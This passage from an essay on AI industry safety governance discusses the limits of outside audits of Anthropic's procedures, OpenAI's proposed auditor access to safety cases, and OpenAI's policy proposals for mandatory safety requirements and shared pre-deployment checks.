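Unlike these reviews, an audit is something the company cannot easily skip. About once a year, Anthropic pays an outside firm to check whether it followed its own main procedures, but by design the firm does not check whether the conclusions were right. An auditor could confirm that the chief executive received the report and that the board heard about it promptly, but would have no reason to ask about the lowest answer in a survey. British railway auditors who followed paper trails had the same limitation. OpenAI's September guidelines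 would go further by giving auditors enough access to verify a safety case's claims.

The companies made all these promises to themselves and can change them. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) committed OpenAI to working for mandatory national safety requirements and, until Congress acts, to supporting state laws. The AI-assisted news summary *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes a later proposal that would require all developers to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing agreed levels of capability. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI had not yet proposed where to set the threshold or how a developer would pass. An approver who refused to sign under such a rule would at least know that competitors faced the same test.
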